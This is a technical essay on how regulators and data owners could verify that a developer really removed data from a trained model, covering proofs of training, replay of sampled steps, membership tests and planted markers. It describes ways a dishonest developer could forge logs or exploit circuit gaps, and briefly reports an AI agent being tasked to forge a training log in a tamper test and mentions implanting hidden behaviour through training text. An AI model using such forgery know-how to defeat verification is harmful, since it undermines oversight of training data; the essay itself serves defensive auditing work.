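The developer in the running case trained for 100,000 steps. Proving them all would take about 4.2 years at Kaizen's 22 minutes per step, and nearly three years even at 15 minutes. For exact removal, the developer would have to prove the retraining run as well as the original, which would almost double the time.

If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, Kaizen would take over 3,300 years for a model with 8 billion weights instead of 10 million. At zkDL's rate of just under a second, the smaller model would take about 28 hours and the larger one about two and a half years. The real times could be much longer, because neither system has proved anything on that scale and a batch of 100 long documents requires far more computation than a batch of small images. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models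 with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, but it proves one pass through a finished model, not a training run.

Recursion doesn't reduce the developer's work. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that any protocol that proves the whole training process requires work proportional to the number of steps. Simple models whose loss has a single lowest point are an exception, because the developer only has to show that its final weights are at that point, without proving the steps that led there. This shortcut doesn't work for language models, because a deep network's loss has many low points.

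The developer can divide the work among many machines. After training, it knows the weights before and after every step, so different machines can prove different steps at the same time. A thousand machines would cut Kaizen's 4.2 years to about a day and a half, plus the time to join the proofs. The total computation would stay the same, and so would most of the cost. The developer would also have to store the weights from every step or recompute them from occasional checkpoints.

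A developer can also arrange the training so that there is less to prove. Wang and colleagues note that with SISA, the developer needs a new proof only for the shards that held deleted records. If all 200 newspaper articles were in one of twenty equal shards, proving the retrain with Kaizen would take about 11 weeks instead of 4.2 years. If the articles were spread across all twenty shards, this would save no time.

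Proving only the unlearning step saves far more. If an approximate method took 1,000 adapter steps at 17 seconds each, the developer could prove them in under five hours. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest skipping the proof of training where users trust the original run, as they might in a medical study that collects its data once and only deletes records afterwards. A newspaper that suspects the developer of secretly using its articles has no reason to trust the original run. Without a proof of that training, the newspaper can't tell whether the developer removed the articles from the model trained on them, or whether the stored updates the developer subtracted were genuine. Replaying a sample of the training steps provides some evidence of the original training with less computation than a full proof.

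### A valid proof of a removal that failed

A proof that the developer ran an approximate method correctly doesn't measure how far the result is from a retrained model. Maheri and colleagues write of their own system, "Semantic forgetting is not a cryptographic guarantee." They had to test separately whether the method worked, and accuracy on the kind of images the model was supposed to forget fell from 89.5 to 50.2 percent, very close to the 50.1 percent they got by retraining. This is good evidence that the method worked on that model, but a phone's proof that it had run the method would have been just as valid if accuracy had stayed at 89.5 percent.

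The protocol of Eisenhofer and colleagues has the same limit in a more extreme form. Their security theorem holds for any three functions the parties agree on. If the agreed unlearning function returned the weights unchanged, the developer could move a record to the deleted list, prove that it had run the function correctly, and pass every check with the old model. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore insist that the parties choose meaningful functions, and compare this to a browser and a website agreeing on a secure encryption method before they exchange data. A regulator would need to test the unlearning method, preferably against a reference retrain, before accepting proofs that the developer ran it.

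Retraining is a much safer choice of function, but the developer may still influence the result by choosing which records go into each batch. Wang and colleagues describe a developer that looks for batches of permitted records whose gradients closely match those of batches containing the deleted record. With 1,024 records and batches of 10, there are about 3 × 10²³ batches to choose from. If the developer finds good enough matches, it can prove that it retrained without the deleted record and still end up with nearly the old model.

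Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their protocol with steps on single records, in an order fixed by the agreed seed, although Wang and colleagues say it works only when every step uses the whole dataset. But whoever chooses the seed could try many first. To address this, Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers along with proof that the developer didn't pick them. The developer then has only about 103 batches in each pass through the data and chooses none of them. This makes a useful match far less likely, but Wang and colleagues don't prove how unlikely.

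Random batches don't help if the retain set contains a near-copy of the deleted record. For this case, Wang and colleagues add a proof that flags any record whose gradient is very close to the deleted one's. They leave open what should happen to a flagged record. It may belong to somebody else who wants it kept, and a malicious user could submit deletion requests to get other people's data removed.

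### Mistakes in the circuit

A proof covers only what its circuit checks, and a missing check can make the whole proof worthless. Sharma found and fixed such an omission in the verifier for linear regression. The gradient of a linear model depends on the error, which is the difference between the model's prediction and the record's true value. The verifier did not check that the errors used in training were consistent with the true values.

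In the one-weight example, when the developer retrains on B alone, the weight starts at 0 and B's value is 4, so the error is 4 and the weight moves halfway, to 2. With the check missing, the developer could claim an error of 5, which would move the weight to 2.5, exactly its value in the old model. The developer would then have a valid proof of retraining without having removed anything.

Melissaris and colleagues describe a less obvious mistake, which they say can affect many proof systems for machine learning. These systems calculate modulo a large number, so results past that number wrap round to the start. If that number is 101 and values are counted in tenths, B's value is 40 and the honest update is half of that, 20. The circuit can't divide directly, so the developer supplies an answer *z* and a remainder *r* of 0 or 1, and the circuit checks that 2*z* + *r* = 40. The honest values,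 20 and 0, pass, but so do 70 and 1, because 2 × 70 + 1 = 141, which is 40 modulo 101. The developer could therefore claim that the weight had moved to 7 instead of 2.

The circuit should also check the size of the answer. An honest *z* can't be more than 50 here, so the circuit should reject 70. In a decision tree, a similar trick could reverse a comparison between two numbers and let the developer pass off a poor split as the best one. Melissaris and colleagues check the range of every intermediate value in their circuit to prevent this.

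Other gaps come from the design of the statement being proved. In the ZK-APEX scheme, the equations for adjusting the weights use a table of numbers that the phone computes from its private data. The circuit checks that the table matches a commitment, but doesn't check how the phone computed it. Whoever controls the phone could therefore try to choose numbers that steer the adjustment towards restoring what the company wanted removed. In zkUnlearner, the formula for drawing a random record from a set of *N* takes the remainder after dividing by *N* − 1. This has only *N* − 1 possible results, so one record can never be picked. The proof would still pass, although leaving out a single record is unlikely to matter much.

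Running honest examples through the system won't reveal mistakes like these, because a missing check never makes an honest proof fail. A regulator should have independent experts read the circuit and try to prove false claims, for example by changing one label in a retraining run. If the verifier accepts such a proof, the regulator can't rely on any other proof from the same circuit.

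## Checking a training log by re-running sampled steps

If a cryptographic proof of every training step would take too much computation, a developer can instead keep a log of the run and let a verifier repeat some of the steps. If a repeated step produces the weights recorded in the log, the verifier has evidence that the developer carried out that step as described. In the one-weight example, an accurate log of retraining on record B alone shows the weight moving from 0 to 2. If the developer kept the old weight of 2.5 and logged a single step from 0 to 2.5, anyone repeating the step would get 2, which doesn't match the log.

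Re-running sampled steps takes far less computation than a proof and works with ordinary floating-point training. However, someone other than the developer usually has to see the data and weights for those steps, and a false step outside the sample goes unnoticed.

### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this kind of check for ownership disputes. A company whose model had been stolen could use its log to show that it had done the training. The log contains periodic checkpoints of the weights, a list of the records in each batch, hashes of those records, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, then signs and dates it. The developer can keep the records until the verifier asks for a particular batch, because the hashes prevent it from substituting others later.

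The verifier then does the following:

1. It checks that the starting weights are fresh random numbers. If the developer started from an earlier model, the verifier asks for that model's log as well.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each of these, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the logged steps, and checks that the result is within a set tolerance of the later checkpoint.

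The first check is important for removal because the developer could log a run that starts at 1 and trains on B alone. The step from 1 to 2.5 would be reproducible, even though training on A produced the starting weight of 1. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to distinguish random starting weights from trained ones. In experiments on two image networks, the test could distinguish them after an average of seven training steps for one network and a single step for the other.

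The verifier has to check short stretches of training because tiny numerical differences build up over long ones. When Jia and colleagues repeated all the thousands of steps used to train a small image network, with the same starting weights and batches, the result was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. When they restarted from the logged weights at every step, the largest error was about 0.1 percent of that distance.

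Researchers later adapted the method to unlearning. As Xue and colleagues describe it, the developer logs the retraining run, and the verifier checks that the steps are reproducible and that no logged batch contains a record from the forget set. They also report that researchers later produced false logs that passed verification.

The original scheme is hard to apply to removal partly because it was designed to stop someone from claiming a model without doing the work of training it. A developer faking a removal has already trained the model and may be willing to spend heavily to keep it. Checking only the largest weight updates may also miss a step that secretly used one newspaper article, since that step need not be among them.

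### Deriving the data order from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call proof of training data. The log should convince a verifier of which data produced the model, even if a dishonest developer is willing to spend more than the model cost to train. They admit that their tools don't provably achieve this, but they catch the attacks on proof of learning that other researchers had published by then.

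Their first repair takes away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. The developer hashes every record, joins the hashes together with a short number of its own choosing, *r*, and hashes the result to get a random seed:

seed = hash(hash of record 1, hash of record 2, …, hash of the last record, *r*)

A public formula turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the records. The number *r* lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. A verifier that has only the hashes of the records can recompute the seed, so it can check the starting weights exactly, without a statistical test.

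Changing a single character in one record gives a completely different order. The developer in the running case therefore can't delete the newspaper's 200 articles from the log of its original run and present the rest as a log of retraining. The shorter list has a different seed, which requires different starting weights and a different order. This is a minor drawback for an honest developer, which can no longer restart from a checkpoint saved before the first article and has to repeat the whole run.

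The method requires the developer to have the data before training starts. If the data arrive in several large collections, the developer can compute a new seed for each. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which is commonly used in the later stages of training a chatbot, because the model generates much of its own training material.

### Testing for recent memories

The verifier also needs a cheap way to examine the parts of the log that it doesn't repeat. Choi and colleagues found that a language model is briefly better at predicting the documents it has just trained on. They measure this for a document *d* by comparing it with documents held out of training:

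memorisation of *d* = average loss on held-out documents − loss on *d*

Suppose the average loss on held-out documents is 3.0. If the loss on *d* falls from 3.0 at one checkpoint to 2.8 at the next, its memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the developer trained on *d* between the two checkpoints.

They tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 18,000 steps and saved every 1,000 steps. On average, memorisation of each segment's documents peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. They found the same pattern in published models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in the larger models, and in the smallest it became faint towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

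To check the order of the data, the verifier samples documents that the log assigns to a segment and counts how many show a larger jump than the median training document. If the log gives the wrong order, about half should. The chance that at least 65 out of 100 would do so is then under 0.2 percent.

A similar test puts an upper limit on how much of a segment the developer could have skipped. Skipped documents would behave like held-out ones, so 10 percent of them would have jumps in the lowest tenth of the held-out range. If only 0.5 percent of the segment's documents have jumps that small, the developer can have skipped at most about 5 percent of the segment. In 20 trials on GPT-2, using 1 percent of the data, this estimate consistently separated honest segments from segments where Choi and colleagues had skipped as little as 5 percent. It was too loose to be useful on the model with 70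 million weights.

These tests take little computation. Each needs only the loss on a few documents, which takes about a third as much computation as training on them. The full set requires four such measurements on 1 percent of the data, or about 1.3 percent of the computation used for training. Re-running any training steps adds to this total.

Undeclared data are much harder to find, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. In the experiments, repeating the affected segment revealed undeclared data, but the smallest addition tested was about 3 percent of a segment. In the running case, a segment of 1,000 steps contains 100,000 documents. Even if the developer hid all 200 articles in one segment, they would make up only 0.2 percent of it. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions and can't yet detect copyright violations.

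A verifier checking a removal has the advantage of knowing what to look for. It could measure memorisation of the 200 articles at every checkpoint of the supposed retraining run and check for jumps. The experiments don't show whether this would work for so few documents.

The verifier in this scheme receives the data, code and weights, and needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run. To reduce the hardware needed, Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier pick a segment and the developer repeat it on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often for the verifier to test. The two parties can narrow the segment further until it is short enough for the verifier to repeat.

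### How many steps to repeat

Suppose the developer's log of 100,000 steps contains 200 false ones, one for each article it secretly kept using. If the verifier repeats a random share *p* of the steps and the log has *f* false ones, the chance that it misses them all is about

(1 − p)^f

If 200 of 100,000 training steps are false and the verifier re-runs 1,500 steps chosen at random, or 1.5 percent, the chance of missing every false step is about 0.985²⁰⁰, or 5 percent. The verifier therefore has about a 95 percent chance of re-running at least one false step. With fewer false steps, the number of checks needed to keep the same chance rises steeply.

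| False steps among 100,000 | Random checks for a 95 percent chance of hitting one | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,500 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 13,900 | 14% |
| 2 | 77,600 | 78% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

Re-running sampled steps therefore works well for catching a developer that faked most of a retraining run, but it is weak evidence that the developer left out one person's record. The verifier must choose the steps at random, and only after the developer has committed to the log.

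The random order from the previous scheme makes a sampled step more likely to include one of the 200 articles, because it scatters them over almost 200 batches in the original run. A developer that chose its own order could have packed them into two batches. The random order does not scatter documents that the developer never declared.

To repeat a single step, the verifier needs the weights from just before it. For a model with 8 billion weights, saving them at every step would take 1.6 petabytes, the same as storing every batch's update. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take 1.6 terabytes, but the verifier would have to re-run training from the checkpoint before each chosen step. Checking 1,500 random steps this way would mean repeating over 90 percent of the run.

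Checking by repeating whole segments takes less computation if the false steps are spread out. If 200 false steps are scattered over 100 segments, two random segments have a 98 percent chance of including at least one. But if the developer put them all in the same segment, the verifier would need to repeat 95 segments to have a 95 percent chance of finding them.

The developer can instead log only a hash of the weights after each step, which takes 3.2 megabytes for the whole run, and regenerate the weights when asked. This works only if the developer can repeat its own training exactly.

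### Reproduction error and the choice of tolerance

Repeating a training step exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. A computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up huge numbers of terms, and their software runs speed tests to decide how to arrange the work, so the order can change from one run to the next.

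Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the resulting reproduction error. They trained four small networks, repeated each logged step ten times, and recorded the largest distance between the original and repeated weights. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For LeNet, an image network with about 62,000 weights, they found errors of roughly these sizes:

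| Number format and settings | Same type of GPU | Different type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, normal settings | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 32-bit, deterministic settings | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 16-bit (float16) | 0.000009 | Not reported |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 0.00007 | Not reported |

Deterministic settings make the software add numbers in a fixed order. They removed the error completely when the hardware and software matched, but not when the GPU type differed. The 16-bit formats are faster but produce larger errors, especially bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits than float16.

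The verifier has to set its tolerance above the errors an honest developer would produce and below those a dishonest one would. This is easy when the developer has replaced a whole batch. Even when Suliman and colleagues used existing methods to find substitutes that resembled the original batch as closely as possible, the resulting error was at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest training in the 32-bit and float16 formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16.

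Replacing one record in a batch of 100 is much harder to detect, because the other 99 still contribute what they did before. In bfloat16, the error from a single substitution was sometimes no larger than honest reproduction error, depending on the record and the stage of training. A record that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so replacing it with another such record changes the weights very little. The newspaper's case involves this kind of single substitution, with one article in each affected batch of 100.

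Jia and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance to the average size of a few training updates. That may be adequate for telling one company's model from another's, but it is far too loose for checking a removal, because one article contributes only about a hundredth of a single update.

A strict tolerance can cause honest developers to fail the check. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier that measures the error on its own GPU and sets the tolerance at 0.00000001. A developer that trained honestly on another type of GPU could produce an error 100 times larger than that and fail. If the verifier relaxes the tolerance to avoid this, a dishonest developer can submit a log with larger discrepancies and still pass.

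Some researchers would accept no difference between the log and the re-run, since the same software on the same hardware should give the same result. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic as a general rule, because the original hardware is often unavailable, but think it may be necessary where the stakes are high. Removal orders are a promising case for this strict standard because the regulator writes the order before the retraining happens, and can therefore require the developer to use deterministic settings and keep matching hardware for the checks.

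Requiring a re-run step to match the log exactly would leave very little room to substitute other data. For simple, fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that two different records can't have exactly the same gradient. Different batches can have the same gradient if their records may contain any numbers. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding such a batch made of valid records may be infeasible, and nobody knows an efficient way to do it.

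It is less clear whether developers of large models could meet the requirement. The largest network in these measurements had under 6 million weights. In the 2021 experiments by Jia and colleagues, deterministic settings roughly halved the error over a full run of one image network but didn't reduce it for another. The settings also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

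### Training Witnesses

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both proof of learning and the verification of training data among the field's unsolved problems. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), posted in September, presents the first system of this kind to run on language models with over a billion weights at a practical cost. It avoids much of the trouble with stored checkpoints and mismatched hardware by repeating the sampled steps during training, on the developer's own machines. A recording program does the following at each step:

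1. It records a short fingerprint of the weights, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch, along with hashes of the batch and of the optimiser's state. The state consists of running averages that many training methods use to adjust the size of each update.
2. The developer carries out the step, and the program records the new sketch and the new hash of the state.
3. The program hashes these records to get a random number, which decides whether to check the step. The developer can't predict the outcome before it has committed to the result.
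4. For a checked step, the program restores the earlier weights and state, repeats the step, and compares the results.

The program signs every record and links the records in a hash chain.

Computing a sketch is much faster than storing a full copy. In simplified form, the sketch of a row of three weights might be the first plus twice the second plus three times the third. Changing any one weight changes this total. To keep it the same, the developer would have to make changes to at least two weights that cancel out, such as adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. The real sketches contain many such totals, so the developer would have to change many weights to keep them all the same. As a second safeguard, the program compares one randomly chosen weight exactly whenever it repeats a step.

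The batch hashes include one for every fixed-length run of tokens, so a verifier can search the log for a passage from an article. As with other hashes, this search finds only exact matches.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1 percent of steps checked, training the largest model took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A 30-day run slowed by that much would take just under 36 days. The verifier can check the finished log on a single processor core, without storing all of it at once.

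They also inserted, removed and swapped training text to test whether the system would detect the changes. It caught almost all of those that involved as much text as earlier research had found necessary to implant hidden behaviour in a model. The memorisation test from Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect inserted text. Smaller changes are less likely to be caught because only a sample of steps is checked. If 1 percent of steps are checked, the chance of catching a developer is about 87 percent for 200 false steps, 18 percent for 20, and 1 percent for one.

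The mathematical guarantee is weaker than this in one respect. Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of *k* false steps passing is at most ε^k, where ε is the highest chance that any one false step escapes. If a step used the wrong article, it would normally change the optimiser's state as well as the weights, and ε would be 0.99 with 1 percent of steps checked. But a developer might alter the weights directly, leave the state alone, and choose changes that the sketch misses. In that case,

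ε = 1 − p × g / W

where *p* is the share of steps checked, *g* is the smallest number of weights that such a change must touch, and *W* is the total number of weights. If *g* is 1,000 and *W* is 2 billion, the guaranteed chance of catching 200 such changes is about one in a million. The evidence that the system can catch them comes from experiments. On a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma searched for changes that would avoid the sketch, and the sketch still detected those that meaningfully changed the model's output.

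### What a witness can show about a removal

A verifier can query the log to check whether the developer used a particular text (a membership query) or left it out (an exclusion query). Verifying a removal claim requires exclusion queries. Liu and Sharma offer these only for what they call open training, where the verifier has the training data as well as the model. If the developer releases only the weights, the verifier can make only membership queries. If the developer offers only a chat interface or similar access, the verifier can make neither.

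The newspaper therefore couldn't use a witness to confirm on its own that a closed model's training left out its articles. A regulator could if the developer gave it the data and weights, or if both sides trusted a neutral facility to hold them. The verifier also needs the starting weights, since the log alone can't rule out that the developer began with a model already trained on the articles.

The system also depends on the recording program, which runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that a dishonest developer can change the training script, the data and the contents of memory. To protect the program, they distribute it in scrambled form with its secret keys hidden in the code. They assume that the developer can't imitate the program, extract its code, or alter it without invalidating the log. If this assumption is wrong, the developer could sign a false log,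 and the sketches and random checks would offer no protection.

The evidence for the assumption is thin. Part of the program runs in the same Python session as the developer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against tampering there as a best effort. In a small test, they gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and told it to produce a convincing false log. It had not succeeded after eight hours, but a company trying to save a valuable model could put a team of engineers on the problem for months. Liu and Sharma did not commission a full professional audit and don't claim that the program is completely secure.

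Their formal argument assumes a stronger design, in which a cryptographic proof shows that the recording program ran correctly. That design would remove the need to trust scrambled code. They chose the scrambled version because it is faster, and the figure of 1.19 applies to that version.

A regulator would also have to prevent a developer from retrying until a false log passes. The proof assumes that the verifier registers each run in advance and counts an abandoned run as a failure. If a log has 200 false steps and the verifier checks 1 percent of all steps, the log passes about 13 percent of the time, so a developer that could hide its failures would need seven or eight attempts on average to pass.

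## Testing whether deleted records still influence a model

A verifier needs the log, the data and the weights to replay a training run. If it can only use the finished model, it can use membership inference, which tests whether the model still predicts the deleted records unusually well. Like the memorisation test for training logs, this method compares the model's loss on those records with its loss on similar records that the developer never used. A lower loss on the deleted records suggests that the developer trained on them.

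Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so a low loss alone is weak evidence that a model trained on them. A routine weather report may have a lower loss than a poem that was in the training data. One correction is to divide each loss by the loss of an earlier model that trained on neither the deleted records nor the unused ones they are compared with. If an article's loss falls from 3.0 in the earlier model to 2.4 in the tested one, its score is 0.8. An unused article whose loss falls only from 3.0 to 2.9 scores 0.97.

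Researchers usually summarise the comparison with the AUC, the chance that a random record from one group scores higher than a random record from the other. At 0.5 the scores don't separate the groups, and at 0 or 1 they separate them perfectly. Developers and researchers often take an AUC near 0.5 as a sign that the model has forgotten the records. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) shows that a correct removal can fail this test and a ruined model can pass it, and sets out a procedure to prevent both mistakes.

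### Checking the test on a reference retrain

Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two language models, with about 1 billion and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 records at a time. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Each group of 1,000 records was split into a forget set of 200 and a retain set of 800. They then fine-tuned each starting model on only the retain set to get a reference retrain, which shows how a model should behave after a correct removal. They did this three times with different random choices, on two benchmarks, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (text from books).

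Since fine-tuning of the reference retrain never used the forget set, a valid membership test should give it an AUC of about 0.5. Gulati and Wunder accept a test only if the average falls between 0.45 and 0.55. They got these results:

| Comparison records | Llama, 1 billion weights | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, as supplied | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, as supplied | 0.122 | 0.257 |
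| BookMIA, unused records from the same pool as the forget set | Not tested | 0.523 |

At 0.122, the same group scored higher in about 88 percent of pairs, although the model had not been fine-tuned on either group. A regulator relying on that test would have rejected a perfect removal.

The likely cause is the choice of comparison records. BookMIA labels books by whether they were probably in a model's original training data, and the two labels cover different books. Gulati and Wunder drew the forget and retain sets from books with one label and the comparison records from books with the other. Fine-tuning on the retain set therefore affected the forget set and the comparison records differently. When they replaced the comparison records with unused ones from the same source as the forget set, the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. This result supports their explanation, but they made the change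 after seeing the problem and for only one model, so it doesn't show that every BookMIA test fails.

Testing the original model first would not have revealed the mismatch, because the AUC before fine-tuning was about 0.46 on both benchmarks, within the accepted range.

A newspaper could easily make the same mistake by comparing its deleted articles with articles from another newspaper or a later year. It would do better to compare them with articles of its own that date from the same period and that the developer never had, if any exist.

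### Requiring three results from the same model

A model's losses also change for reasons unrelated to deletion. To measure this, Gulati and Wunder express each change in the forget set's average loss as a fraction of the change that retraining produces:

targeted shift = (loss after removal − loss before) ÷ (loss of the reference retrain − loss before)

If the loss is 2.0 before removal, 2.5 in the reference retrain and 2.3 in the model under test, the shift is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. A shift of 0 means the loss has not changed, and a shift of 1 means it matches the retrained model's loss.

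Repeating the original fine-tuning with different random choices produced an average shift within 0.01 of zero. A routine update on 200 new records deleted nothing but still produced a shift of 0.13 on ArxivMIA and 0.06 on BookMIA. The same update also moved the reference retrain from 1 to 0.91 on ArxivMIA and 0.95 on BookMIA. A verifier should therefore ask what other training took place between the two versions before attributing a small change to the removal.

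The model under test then has to meet three requirements:

1. **Membership.** The AUC is between 0.45 and 0.55, on a test that the reference retrain has already passed.
2. **Targeted change.** The shift on the forget set is at least 0.5, and the retain set's loss changes by no more than 0.2 on the same scale.
3. **Usefulness.** Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, rises by no more than 10 percent on either the retain set or separate test records.

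On ArxivMIA with the Llama model, the reference retrain met all three requirements in every run. Gulati and Wunder then tried three kinds of approximate unlearning, and no setting of any method met all three requirements. The first method alternates steps that raise the loss on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The second, negative preference optimisation, treats the forget set as examples of unwanted answers and limits how strongly training suppresses them. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set.

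Some badly damaged models would have passed if the membership requirement had been the only one. Gulati and Wunder tried the first method at seven strengths. At four of them, the average AUC was in the accepted range, but perplexity on the retain set rose to between 13 and 49 million times its earlier value. On the repaired BookMIA test, an aggressive version of the method scored 0.501, closer to 0.5 than the reference retrain's 0.523, but training had collapsed in two of the three runs.

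Averages across runs can also mislead. At one strength, the average results met the requirements for targeted change and usefulness, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. The developer releases one model, so the verifier should judge that model.

Gulati and Wunder chose their thresholds as practical tolerances, and they are fairly generous, since a model could pass if its loss changed only half as much as it does with retraining. The failures come from small models, a limited range of settings and at most 100 updates per method, so they don't show that these methods can never work.

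### Why the original training data are harder to test

The procedure covers records added during fine-tuning, where the evaluator knows what data was used and can repeat the training without the forget set. It doesn't cover unknown data from pretraining, the much larger first stage of training on web pages, books and other text. If a deleted record was also in the pretraining data, the retrained reference model would have learned from it too.

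The computation needed for reference retrains is another obstacle. If the newspaper's 200 articles were among the 10 million documents of the main training run, a reference retrain would take as much computation as exact removal, and the developer could release the retrained model instead. For fine-tuning, the developer can limit the computation by validating a test on a few reference retrains and then using it to judge methods that need less computation. For large models, Xue and colleagues suggest as future work that developers could get approximate references by retraining only certain parts of the model, or by retraining on small subsets of the data.

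*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) lists further difficulties. It is hard to assemble comparison data that resemble a huge training set. A record the model saw only a few times may leave a weak signal. Near-copies, which already complicate the choice of a forget set, also make the distinction between used and unused texts less clear.

An AUC near 0.5 may mean that the model had learned little from the record to begin with. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) compares ten models trained on a full set of market data with ten trained without a chosen year. When the original models had strongly memorised a crisis year, their losses differed clearly from those of the retrained models. When they had memorised little, the two groups' losses overlapped, even though the second group was trained without that year. A verifier should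 therefore run the same test on the model from before the removal. If that model also scores about 0.5, the test can't detect whether the developer removed anything.

Pooling records can hide a signal too. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.517 for 16 records. Comparing the two conditions separately for each record gave a median AUC of 0.67, with all 16 above 0.5. This may be because different records have scores on different scales. Suppose one record scores 1 without training and 2 with it, a second scores 11 and 12, a third 21 and 22, and so on. Each record's scores separate the two conditions perfectly, but the pooled AUC for 16 such records is only 0.53.

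A text with a low membership score may still be recoverable. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) distinguishes deleting a record (removing its influence) from erasing content (making a text unrecoverable, whatever its source). In experiments with planted secrets, every membership test flagged one secret that the extraction attacks failed to recover. A single prompt recovered another secret word for word, although none of the commonly used membership tests had flagged it. A person worried about a leaked address therefore needs extraction tests as well as a membership test.

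### Planting a marker before training

Data owners can get much stronger evidence if they prepare before handing over their data. *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) proposes that some users hide a private marker in their records. A user might change four pixels in half of her photographs and give them all the same wrong label, such as "ship". A model trained on them learns to answer "ship" for pictures with those four pixels. After asking for her data to be deleted, she sends the model new pictures with the marker and counts how often it gives that answer. She doesn't need the output probabilities, but the developer must not be able to tell that the queries are hers.

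Suppose the marker works 90 percent of the time before removal and 10 percent after a genuine removal, when the model gives the chosen answer only by chance. She sends ten pictures and concludes that the data are still in use if the marker works more than five times. If each query succeeds independently with probability *r*, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* queries is

C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

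where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* queries out of *n*. Adding up the chances of six to ten successes at *r* = 0.1 gives 0.015 percent, which is her risk of accusing an honest developer. Adding up zero to five successes at *r* = 0.9 gives 0.16 percent, her risk of missing data that are still in use. Both error rates are therefore below 0.2 percent after only ten queries.

Sommer and colleagues measured similar rates. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, markers worked 96 percent of the time if the data were still in use and 8 percent if they weren't. Across six image and text datasets, the rates ranged from 75 to almost 100 percent for data still in use and from 0.08 to 26 percent for data that weren't. With 30 queries and a 0.1 percent risk of a false accusation, the risk of missing undeleted data is, by the formula, below one in a billion on every dataset. A membership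 test with the same number of queries and the same risk of a false accusation would miss undeleted data 72 to 99.8 percent of the time.

Those tiny risks depend on average success rates, but individual markers vary. For example, a marker that resembles another user's can keep working after its owner's data are deleted. If this variation is taken into account, a single user on CIFAR-10 would miss undeleted data about 4 percent of the time, and three users who pooled their results would miss it less than 0.001 percent of the time.

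The test is much weaker against partial removal. Sommer and colleagues removed different shares of the marked CIFAR-10 photographs before training and calculated how often 30 queries would miss the rest:

| Marked records removed | Marker success rate | Chance of missing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | Practically zero |
| 50% | 81% | Practically zero |
| 70% | 25% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 99.9% |

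A developer that left 30 percent of the marked records in the training data would therefore usually pass. Markers are good for catching a developer that ignored a deletion request or deleted only half of the records, but they can't show that every record is gone.

Markers also can't help someone whose data wasn't marked before training. Xu, Zhu and Zhou (2024) add in *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* that markers can stop working after the developer fine-tunes the model or prunes it (removes some of its weights). Sommer and colleagues found only a marginal drop in the markers' effectiveness after further training on 3,840 new photographs, but they still recommend testing soon after the deletion request. Xu, Zhu and Zhou propose instead that a trusted third party reconstruct training records from the weights before and after removal and compare the results. This works on unmarked records,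 but the third party needs access to the weights.

Another variation, from *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), uses pairs of records. The user alters the first record so that training on it changes the model's answer about the second. She then asks for only the first record to be deleted and checks the model's answer about the second.

A newspaper can't use methods that rely on pixels and labels, but Xue and colleagues describe a method for language models called WaterDrum. The owner of the text adds a watermark, a subtle statistical pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. A model trained on the text produces writing with traces of the pattern, which should disappear after a successful removal. The newspaper could check for these traces in ordinary chatbot replies, provided it had watermarked its articles before the developer collected them.

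### Measuring what remains in the internal signals

A model's answers can change while its internal signals still distinguish the deleted records from others. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure this by running the same records through the old and new versions of a model and collecting the numbers that each version produces in its final layer. They then train a simple classifier for each version to tell from these numbers whether a record was deleted. The two classifiers must give matching predictions, so they can use only information that both versions contain.

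The calculation divides the old version's information about membership into two parts:

information in the old version = information only the old version has + information both versions share

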